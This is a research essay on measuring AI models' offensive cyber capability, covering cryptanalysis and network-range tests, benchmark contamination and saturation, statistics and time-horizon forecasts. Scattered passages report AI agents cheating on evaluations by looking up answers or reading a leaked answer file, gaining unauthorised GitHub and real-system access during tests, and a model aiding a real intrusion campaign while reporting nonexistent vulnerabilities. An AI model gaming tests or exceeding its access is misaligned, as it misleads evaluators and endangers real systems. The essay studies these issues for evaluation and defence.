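None of the three tests shows who supplied the new framing. This is clearest in the factoring problem, where the checker evaluates only the finished program, so the score would be the same whether the idea came from a model, a mathematician or the two working together.

People don't take part in the attempts in the other two tests, but the task itself can reveal part of the framing. CryptanalysisBench specifies which security properties the agent can attack. Its instructions also state that a practical attack exists, even for schemes with no known one. That assurance could matter a lot, since Mythos Preview at first gave up on AES.

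People chose the targets for the HAWK and AES attacks and guided the model over several days, so those results differ in an important way from a benchmark score from a two-hour run without help. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) blurs this difference by presenting the attacks as products of the benchmark.

Fluri and colleagues came closest to separating the idea from its execution when they repeated Tier 1 with a description of the known attack among the agent's files. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 schemes to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40 and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. The description helped mostly by steering the agent towards an easier target. In almost half of the successful attempts the agent never opened the description, and sometimes it deliberately avoided it because it considered it a leaked solution. On one signature scheme, Sonnet 5 did worse with the description.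 It followed the published attack and failed to finish, whereas without the description it had found a forgery that took seconds.

A cleaner experiment would vary the amount of help and make sure the agent reads it. In some attempts at the Königsberg bridge problem, the agent would get only the map. In others it would also get advice to count the bridges at each piece of land, and in a third group it would get Euler's rule. If a model succeeded only with the rule, this would show that it could apply the reformulation but not that it could find it.

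This test needs a problem whose solution is known but that no model has seen. Companies have such a problem whenever they hold back a discovery while outside experts check it, as Anthropic did with HAWK for at least several weeks. During that time, they could test other models on the same problem and compare the results with a working attack.

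## Whether test results carry over to defended and real systems

When Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, there were good reasons to doubt that it could do the same to a well-run company. AISI had deliberately built a sequence of weaknesses into the network that led to the database. Real companies make plenty of security mistakes, but they don't plan them to form such a route. The test network also had poor security and no defenders. Later tests have removed some of these advantages, so we can now judge how much the early successes depended on them.

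### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI built Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, to test whether a model could find its own way through a network that specialists had designed to be secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that building it took five months and involved the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many recommended defensive practices, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), nobody intentionally planted a way to compromise it.

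The testers could not be sure in advance that a solution existed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but OpenAI's next two models succeeded so regularly that Sol's failures must reflect its own limits.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of model usage | – | $429 | $168 |

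GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Both models completed every run that wasn't interrupted, so the improvement shows only in time and cost, which fell by 64% and 61% respectively. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

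The models also worked in ways AISI had not seen before in its ranges. They formed hypotheses about where the network might be weak, ran experiments to check them, built their own tools and repaired others.

A year earlier, models could not do this kind of work. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, written in late 2025, tried to explain why models that solved hard puzzles had not caused a wave of fully automated break-ins. The models often issued the right commands, but they could not reliably keep track of what they knew about the target, decide what to test next or change course when a route was blocked. Longer attack chains were an effective barrier. Irregular warned against assuming that these weaknesses would last, and Zero Energy suggests that the warning was right, because an agent that lost track of the network or got stuck at every dead end could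 hardly have succeeded repeatedly in runs that mostly lasted many hours.

### The advantages that remained

AISI tested the models with safeguards off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That should stop a lot of casual misuse, although a refusal rate for single requests can't be converted into a failure rate for whole attacks. Refusals also depend on the developer controlling access to the model, because nobody can enforce them in an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

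Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave the models a foothold inside the network, which AISI had not intended. This is partly realistic, since real networks are full of setup errors and intruders often begin with an employee's stolen password. But the network was weaker than the design the NCSC had reviewed, and the runs can't show whether the models would have broken in from outside.

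The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's practical advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours. Both measures mainly make it harder for attackers to get a first foothold, the stage of an attack about which Zero Energy provides the least evidence. The test therefore gives no reason to think these precautions have stopped working.

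The absence of a security team is probably the biggest difference from a well-defended company. A rough calculation shows how much it could matter, even for models that never fail on an undefended network. Suppose a security team has a probability p of noticing the intruder in any given hour. The chance that an attack lasting t hours finishes unnoticed is then:

chance of finishing unnoticed = (1 − p)ᵗ

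If p is 5% (an invented figure), an attack that takes 42.6 hours would finish unnoticed about 11% of the time, and one that takes 15.4 hours about 45% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would finish unnoticed 76% of the time. Two models with perfect scores on an empty network could therefore have very different success rates on a defended one. The calculation assumes that both models are equally likely to be noticed in any given hour, which may be wrong, because a faster model might also set off more alarms.

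Models show little sign of getting better at staying hidden. In September 2026, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of narrow challenges. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Zero Energy rewarded the two abilities that had improved and did not penalise poor evasion.

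Real security teams miss a great deal, however. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose red teams imitate attackers with permission. The red teams gained control of the domain, the system that manages accounts and access across a network, at both organisations. One security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the other noticed nothing. Two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, but both run critical infrastructure, and detection at one of them was no better than in a cyber range with no defenders.

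Defenders who catch most intruders may still face many attempts because each one is cheap. If a security team stopped 19 out of 20 attacks, and a failed attack cost as much as a successful one, an attacker would spend about $3,400 on model usage per success ($168 ÷ 0.05). This estimate excludes the other costs of an attack, which may well be larger. It also assumes that attackers can keep trying, although a failed attempt may lead the target to close the route or warn others.

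### Beyond a single network

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break this particular network. When every one of n attempts succeeds, a common way to find the lowest plausible success rate is:

lowest plausible rate = 0.05^(1/n)

A model with a success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. But all 12 runs were on the same network. AISI has tested the model on only one hardened network, so the same calculation gives a lower bound of just 5% for the share of such networks it could break. The true share could be far higher, but repeated attacks on one network cannot establish this.

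Results on other simulated networks suggest that such caution is justified. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. On Zero Energy, however, it succeeded in every completed run, so its reliability evidently varies a lot between environments. Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so outsiders can't check which features made some of them harder than AISI's network.

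Irregular's *FrontierCyber* addresses a different part of the objection by replacing simulated targets with real products, including current database software, browsers, image-processing libraries and physical phones. Each challenge specifies the target, the security goal and the agent's starting access, but nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. In some challenges, the agent has to discover a new vulnerability. In others, the testers install an old version with a known flaw, and the agent has to exploit it. A hidden flag confirms success, as in a capture-the-flag task.

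The testers also leave markers that reveal partial progress. For example, they might install an app with a unique name on a phone. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so if an agent with only browser access mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably found a real weakness, even if it never reaches the goal.

Irregular tested both models on the same version of the suite, which is essential because real products change. A challenge becomes harder if a company patches the flaw between two tests, and easier if somebody publishes it.

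| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

These results are hard to dismiss as an artefact of simulation, because GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One affected the then-latest release of a widely used database system and could have let an attacker with network access to a server run commands on it. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the affected companies and projects.

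Other findings would do less damage on their own. A flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine let the model run code, but the testers had switched off the sandbox, which normally contains such code. A real attacker would need a second flaw to escape it. On an up-to-date phone, the model found a flaw that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. This is a security failure, but it falls far short of giving an attacker control of the phone.

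### Labels that did not predict difficulty

The difficulty labels may be inaccurate. Success rates should fall from Easy to Hard, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rose slightly, from 14% to 17%, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

Irregular assigns the difficulty labels before any model attempts a challenge. It considers features such as the programming language, how closely other researchers have examined the software, how many steps an attack is likely to need and how strong the protections are. Because no flaw is planted, nobody knows the true difficulty in advance, and Irregular says individual predictions can be wrong. Some of these features may affect difficulty more for people than for models. Known flaws may also be more common in the Hard group, which would make its challenges easier than they look, but Irregular has not published a breakdown.

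The rise from 17% to 39% on Hard challenges is therefore weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra can solve challenges at a new level of difficulty. The increase from 34 to 86 solved challenges is more reliable because it does not depend on the difficulty labels.

The zero on Elite challenges also comes from fewer attempts than the size of the suite suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol solved at most about 17.5% of the challenges in any group, allowing for rounding. Its 34 successes therefore required at least 194 challenges outside the Elite group, leaving at most 32 in it. Irregular concludes that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That fits the evidence from September, but a single success could change the conclusion.

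This result probably differs from AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra broke a hardened network every time because the two organisations use "hardened" for different things. Zero Energy follows many good practices, but a company network contains many machines, accounts and settings, and an intruder can look for a weakness in any of them. A challenge on a well-protected phone may offer very few ways to reach the goal, and specialists have already searched most of them. A model could therefore be dangerous to a carefully run company and still be unable to break the best-protected products that the company uses. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability also refers to "hardened" targets, so whether a model qualifies depends partly on how one reads the word.

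### What attackers have done with AI

Records of real attacks avoid the problem of artificial targets, but they show less about what the model contributed. The best-known case is GTG-1002, an intrusion campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025. Irregular describes a skilled team that had connected a model to software for coordinating its work. People chose the targets, checked the results and made the key decisions. The model helped gather information, develop exploits, plan movement through networks and handle data, and the attacks were largely AI-driven once people had chosen the targets.

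The model also made mistakes, including reporting vulnerabilities that didn't exist and misdescribing information about targets. Such errors are more serious in a real operation than in a benchmark. On a cyber range, an agent that wrongly believes it has found a flaw wastes some tokens and can try something else. The people behind GTG-1002 had to check the model's claims, and acting on a false one could have exposed them. Their campaign is good evidence that skills measured in tests are useful in real intrusions, but it does not show that the model could have managed without human operators. The campaign took place about a year before the Zero Energy runs, so it is a poor guide to how much help the latest models would need.

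Legal work on real systems gave a similar indication in the same period. The security company XBOW reported that its automated agent had reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws to companies for rewards. Experienced human researchers had previously dominated the ranking. The flaws were in products that people used, although finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack.

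Security evaluations in the summer of 2026 also produced some accidental evidence when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The models mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents show little about advanced hacking skill, but they undermine the assumption that a real system must be harder to enter than a simulated one, because no range designer would include such an easy way in when testing leading models.

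For most of 2026, the number of attacks did not seem to rise along with test scores, though one might expect it to if models were already transforming attacks. In July, CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* mentioned a recent finding that the threat level across the internet had not materially changed, despite the many newly discovered flaws. In late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had still not seen a comparable rise in attacks.

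On 3 November, officials said that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the first compares exploitation with the growth in discovered flaws and the second concerns attacks that used AI. But if the rise did begin in September, the agency took until late November to report it, so a lack of recorded attacks in any given month is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

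The November rise does not confirm the most worrying test results. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers used software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission. In the NCSC's view, the tools these agents use give a typical attacker no new capability, but AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. We would expect this if models had removed an expensive phase of familiar attacks, but it doesn't show that criminals can now do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy.

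The share of known flaws that attackers exploit is also easy to misread. If it stays the same from one year to the next while people find many more flaws, attackers are exploiting more flaws, even though the constant share may suggest that nothing has changed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total doubles in a year while the exploited share stays at 1%:

- First year: 1% of 50,000 flaws = 500 exploited flaws
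- Second year: 1% of 100,000 flaws = 1,000 exploited flaws

If attackers could use only a fixed number of flaws, the extra discoveries would lower the exploited share to 0.5%. A constant share would therefore mean that attackers were keeping pace with discovery. The number of exploited flaws is still a poor measure of the number of attacks, because criminals may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. Any such count also includes only known exploitation, and investigators may not learn until much later that a flaw was used.

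### Tests that could settle the question

The quickest useful experiment would be to repeat the Zero Energy runs with the setup error fixed and the models starting outside the network. If the models still succeeded nearly every time, the unintended foothold could no longer explain the result. If they rarely succeeded, companies would have good evidence that keeping intruders out is still an effective defence against these models. AISI also expects to test other developers' models, which would show whether only OpenAI's have this ability.

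An experiment with active defenders would add the most, and RAND has also called for one. Testers could run the same attack with and without a security team and record when the team noticed the intruder and whether it stopped the attack. A dozen runs in each condition would be enough to detect a large effect. If defenders made no difference, a split as uneven as 12 successes out of 12 without them and 6 out of 12 with them would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Detecting a small effect would take many more runs.

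A human red team should attack the same network under the same conditions. Without that comparison, a success rate of 50% could mean that the model attacked poorly or that the defenders were unusually good. The defenders should not know when an attack will begin, because people watch more closely when they expect an intruder than they do on an ordinary night shift. FrontierCyber could provide a cheaper partial test, since Irregular says future challenges may require an agent to reach its goal without triggering specified alerts. Such a test wouldn't show whether anyone would have acted on the alerts, but it would be much easier to repeat.

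Testers also need more networks. By the same formula, twelve successes on a fair sample of twelve independently designed networks would put the lowest plausible share of breakable networks at 78%. One team would need five years to build twelve networks at five months each. Changing the layout, software and settings of existing ranges would be faster, but variants of one design would probably share some of its weaknesses.

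The most direct evidence would come from authorised exercises at real organisations in which an AI agent acts as the red team. These exercises would need strict limits on what the agent could reach, as the summer's incidents show. Investigators of criminal attacks could also help by recording what the AI did, what people did and how well the victim had defended itself. A rise in break-ins at organisations that install patches promptly and monitor their networks would be much stronger evidence that the test results carry over than a further rise at organisations that neglect these basics.

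## What makes a cyber benchmark trustworthy

Two models have now beaten AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run, so the range can no longer show which of them is more likely to succeed. Testers call this saturation, and it happens to most cyber benchmarks eventually. A benchmark on which every model scores zero can't distinguish between models either. Between these extremes, a higher score should indicate a more capable model, but it can also mean that the model had seen the answers, the testers used a better scaffold, or the attempts went unusually well.

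### Four designs from 2024 and 2025

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) has 15 original challenges that cover all the categories in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what attackers do. The catalogue lists 637 techniques and sub-techniques, so the challenges are a sample of about 2%. The designers avoided published puzzles because models might have memorised them, and kept four of their own challenges private.

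*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. It measures each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. These times come from real competitors, whereas the difficulty labels in Irregular's FrontierCyber are predictions. In 2024, the solve times matched the models' results well. Without hints, none of the eight models solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

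Cybench also introduced partial credit through intermediate questions that lead to the flag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more of the whole tasks than OpenAI's o1-preview (17.5% against 10%), but o1-preview did slightly better on the intermediate questions (46.8% against 43.9%).

MITRE's own framework, *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), came next. It is designed to let security experts add repeatable tests based on real attackers' tactics, and includes three very different benchmarks as examples. In one, models act as attackers on a simulated network. Another is a multiple-choice exam. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* reports that the exam questions contain randomised details, so that a model can't simply recall an answer. But DeepSeek-R1 scored over 90% in the exam's first year, which leaves little room to measure progress.

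*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier benchmarks for telling the agent which machine was vulnerable. Of its 32 challenges, 17 still have one known flaw on one machine. Seven have several machines, usually including fully patched decoys, and five require the agent to go through one machine to reach another. The last three put a firewall with no publicly known weakness in front of the target.

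None of the seven models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, got past a firewall, and Liu and colleagues reasonably concluded that current models did not yet pose a general threat. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra was completing attacks on a hardened network. A benchmark's tasks may stay useful for longer than the conclusions drawn from its first results.

### How Cybench ran out

Zhang and colleagues intended Cybench to remain relevant for years. In their August 2024 paper, the best score with one attempt per task and no hints was 17.5%. By November 2025, the best published score was 82%, according to Irregular. In April 2026, 20 months after the paper, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved each of the 35 tasks it was tested on in all ten attempts. Anthropic judged that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models.

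Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces random error, but how long the benchmark stays useful depends on how hard its hardest tasks are. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, in which an agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, reports that the best results still rose from about 20% when CyberGym was released in June 2025 to 83.1% ten months later.

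Scores become hard to compare long before they reach 100%. Kassianik and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their Cybench results by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from the benchmark and recalculating the score. GPT-5.5 scored 94%, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%, and DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 86%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 95%. Because the intervals overlap, it is unclear which model is better at this kind of task in general. Comparing the two models task by task would be more likely to detect a difference, because some of the variation comes from tasks that are hard for both.

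Scores reported for the same benchmark may come from different sets of tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks, but Kassianik and colleagues ran 39 and Anthropic ran 35. Anthropic also revised some of its earlier figures after finding that it had marked correct answers as wrong.

### Leaked answers

Zhang and colleagues mention a sign of memorisation in another collection of competition puzzles. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 puzzles may have been harder, but that alone would not easily explain a drop to zero.

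Cybench reduced the risk that models had seen its tasks in training by choosing recent ones. Nearly half were newer than the training data of every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That protection ended once developers trained newer models. Irregular's chart of Cybench scores lowers some older models' scores to correct for contaminated data. Unless someone has checked the newer models just as carefully, this correction makes improvement over time look steeper than it was.

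Models can also find answers during a test. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which a model gets information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the scoring. In at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs, the agent succeeded by looking up the answer online. CAISI also found one answer accidentally left in a configuration file that agents could read. These cases are too rare to change a ranking, but 0.3% is a lower bound and excludes answers memorised in training.

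*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) avoids old puzzles by entering agents in live competitions. The agents scored 14.4% on a reused set of puzzles and 6.3% on live ones, according to the summary in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from published solutions. Contamination probably explains only part of each gap, because the live puzzles may have been harder and web search has legitimate uses.

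Training on published tasks can't explain most of the progress since 2024. Irregular wrote its own private tasks to avoid overlap with published ones. On the hard private tasks, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn, around the same time that Cybench scores rose sharply.

### Complaints from companies that sell tests

By July 2026, some security companies were calling public cyber benchmarks worthless. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, Armadin co-founder David Slater calls them "totally saturated" and "useless". The company had reached that conclusion by the end of 2025, and its agents had beaten every one of the benchmarks within four weeks.

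Armadin sells continuous security testing by AI agents, and customers who distrust public scores have more reason to buy it. Its agents had extra training and help from human experts, so their results don't show that an ordinary model had saturated the tests. The best published Cybench score at the time was still 82%.

But people without a product to sell have made similar observations. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warns that tests meant to stay challenging for years are saturated within months. Anthropic has a different interest, because outsiders depend more on a developer's own tests when it stops reporting a public score. However, Anthropic moved to harder tests later in 2026, including ExploitGym, on which the best model had solved only 17.5% of tasks in May. The complaint was valid for the older puzzles but not for public benchmarks in general.

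### Weak testing or a weak model

A low score may reflect poor elicitation, meaning that testers did not get the model to show its full ability. In the 3CB experiments, GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it had to write its commands in XML rather than JSON. The format made little difference to Claude 3 Opus. Testing every model with the same format may therefore favour some models over others.

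Zhang and colleagues tried four scaffolds with their two best models. Each model had three attempts at each task and needed one success.

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Commands with written planning | 7 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Commands only | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Interactive terminal | 8 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Web search | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The models tie with one scaffold, but Claude solves twice as many tasks with another. The difference is four tasks, so it could be partly luck. Agents were also limited to 15 steps and kept only the last three in memory. Some of the later rise in Cybench scores probably came from looser limits rather than better models, just as larger token budgets raised scores on AISI's ranges.

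Better tools can matter even more. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University found that models with no special security training could carry out multi-step attacks on networks with dozens of machines once they had a toolkit that translated their plans into commands. A tester without the toolkit could have concluded that the same models lacked the ability. Safety filters can also make a model look less capable than it is, and they lowered the scores of OpenAI's o1 models on 3CB.

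3CB uses each model's best configuration on each challenge. This makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, but luck can inflate the result. Suppose five configurations all have a true success rate of 30%, and testers run each one ten times. The highest of the five scores will average about 47%. Testers can avoid this by choosing the configuration on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

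### What ten attempts can show

Cyber ranges are expensive to run, so their results often rest on ten or twelve attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) criticises benchmark reports for highlighting one top score without stating its uncertainty. On a well-known programming benchmark, small reported improvements can fall within the noise.

The usual textbook formula for a 95% interval works badly with so few attempts. For 12 successes in 12 it gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty at all, and for 2 in 10 the lower limit is below zero. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of attempts:

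limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96.

| Result | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, first report | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Later Mythos Preview checkpoint on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

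The first two results give no reason to prefer either model. Even the doubling from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The data do support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking Zero Energy. Even if Sol had completed only three runs, it would fail all three while Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs by chance only about once in 455 cases.

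Testers would need about 42 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, and nearly 300 for a difference between 20% and 30%. At the spending limit of $80 per attempt on The Last Ones, the larger difference would cost about $3,400 per model to detect and the smaller about $23,000, so large differences are fairly cheap to confirm.

Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces the uncertainty in its scores less than it would if the results were independent. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) explains that tasks within a benchmark often require the same skills, so a model tends to pass or fail them together, and confidence intervals that ignore this are much too narrow. In Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser, each model had 250 attempts, spread over 50 groups of crashes, but almost every success by Mythos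 Preview used the same two flaws. The test therefore revealed much less about the model's range than 250 separate problems would have. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher, apparently because it had been using its attempts on flaws it recognised as promising but could not exploit.

### One success or reliable success

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a pass. The main Cybench results allow one attempt per task. PACEbench counts a task as solved after one success in five, and 3CB after one success in ten with any configuration. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

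chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but less than a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding in all ten. How reliable it looks therefore depends on whether the benchmark requires one success or ten.

The 97% is also uncertain if the 30% comes from only ten attempts. The lower Wilson limit for the success rate is then 11%, which would reduce the chance of at least one success in ten to about 68%.

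The formula applies to a single task, not to an average over many. A benchmark score of 30% could mean that a model has a 30% chance of solving each task, or that it always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the rest. Ten attempts per task would raise the first model's score to about 97% and leave the second's at 30%. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that agents solved a considerable share of the tasks in one cyber benchmark on some attempts but not on others, so testers can't assume that a model either always or never solves a given task.

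*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* argues against giving agents that operate computers a pass when at least one of several attempts succeeds, because their users need the first attempt to work. The same reasoning applies to an attack in which one failure would alert the target, but not to one that the attacker can keep retrying with little risk or effort. If a benchmark's developers publish the result of every attempt, readers can calculate both the first-attempt success rate and the rate of at least one success in several attempts.

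### Tests that stay within their limits

Models often suspect they are being tested, which makes it harder to know whether they would act the same way in a real attack. In its *Incident Report* (August 2026), AISI disclosed unauthorised access to GitHub during its cyber evaluations.

AISI now requires testers to justify giving an agent internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions outside the task during a test. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Cybench has had a similar check from the start, since every task comes with a script that proves it is solvable.

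Tests should also state what the agent may not do, but instructions alone are a weak safeguard. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, security expert Bruce Schneier approves of UK AISI's changes but doubts that any wording could cover every situation, because so much depends on context that models miss.

Restricting internet access also makes scores more trustworthy, because agents can't look up answers. The Decoder reports that every leading model AISI examined had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. But real attackers have the internet, so a closed test may underestimate them. Allowing only the tools and documents a task needs would remove most opportunities to cheat while handicapping the agent less.

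### Private tests and public tests

Irregular publishes only CyScenarioBench's methods and overall results to keep the benchmark out of training data, so readers have to trust the firm's tasks and grading. Irregular also works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it evaluates. Private benchmarks can still become saturated, and GPT-6 Astra already scores 100% on some of Irregular's private challenges.

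Zhang and colleagues published Cybench's tasks and code so that others could repeat their work and governments would have better evidence. They acknowledged that this might help people build stronger attack agents, but judged the added risk small because similar tools were already public. Publication also let CAISI run the benchmark itself and find the answer left in a Cybench file. A private test might contain the same mistake for years without any outsider knowing.

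A benchmark can publish some tasks and hold back the rest. If a model does much better on the public tasks, contamination is a likely reason. 3CB publishes 11 challenges and withholds the four hardest to keep them from attackers. A model would probably do worse on those four even if it had never seen the public ones. Four is also too few, since a model that failed all four in one attempt each could still have a true success rate of up to 49%. Splitting a larger set at random would make the comparison meaningful, although outsiders couldn't check the private tasks.

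## Whether cyber capability can be forecast

Each time models saturate a cyber benchmark, its replacement starts on a new scale, which makes it hard to track progress over several years. A time horizon partly avoids this by measuring models in human working time, a unit that stays the same across tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) developed the method at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. AISI and others have since applied it to hacking.

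### From task times to a time horizon

The evaluators first time skilled people on a set of tasks and average the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task several times, and the evaluators fit a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are constants for the model. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at a success rate of 80%:

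80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so anyone quoting a horizon has to state the success rate it refers to.

METR (2026) explains that a four-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone, and that models usually finish much faster than people do.

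The formula depends only on the ratio of t to h, so it assumes that doubling a task's length makes it harder by the same amount whether the task takes two minutes or two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this assumption against METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but followed the assumption fairly well elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For tasks longer than those in the data, difficulty might flatten again or rise unusually steeply.

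The measured horizon also depends on whose time evaluators measure. When METR tested its method on its own programming work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Early cyber estimates differed by a similar factor. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used expert time estimates and put the 50% horizon of the best models at 6 minutes, while *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used the times of median participants in a hacking competition and put it at about an hour. The tasks and agents differed too, but a slower comparison group could account for much of the gap. Growth rates are safer to compare across studies than the horizons themselves.

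### How the doubling time changed

AISI estimates cyber horizons from its suite of narrow tasks. It timed experts on just over a third of them and relies on expert estimates for the rest. Each attempt gets 2.5 million tokens, and the institute concentrates on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it will be:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(m/d)

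In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time, d, was 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Over one year, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Over two years, the gap widens to 8-fold versus about 34-fold.

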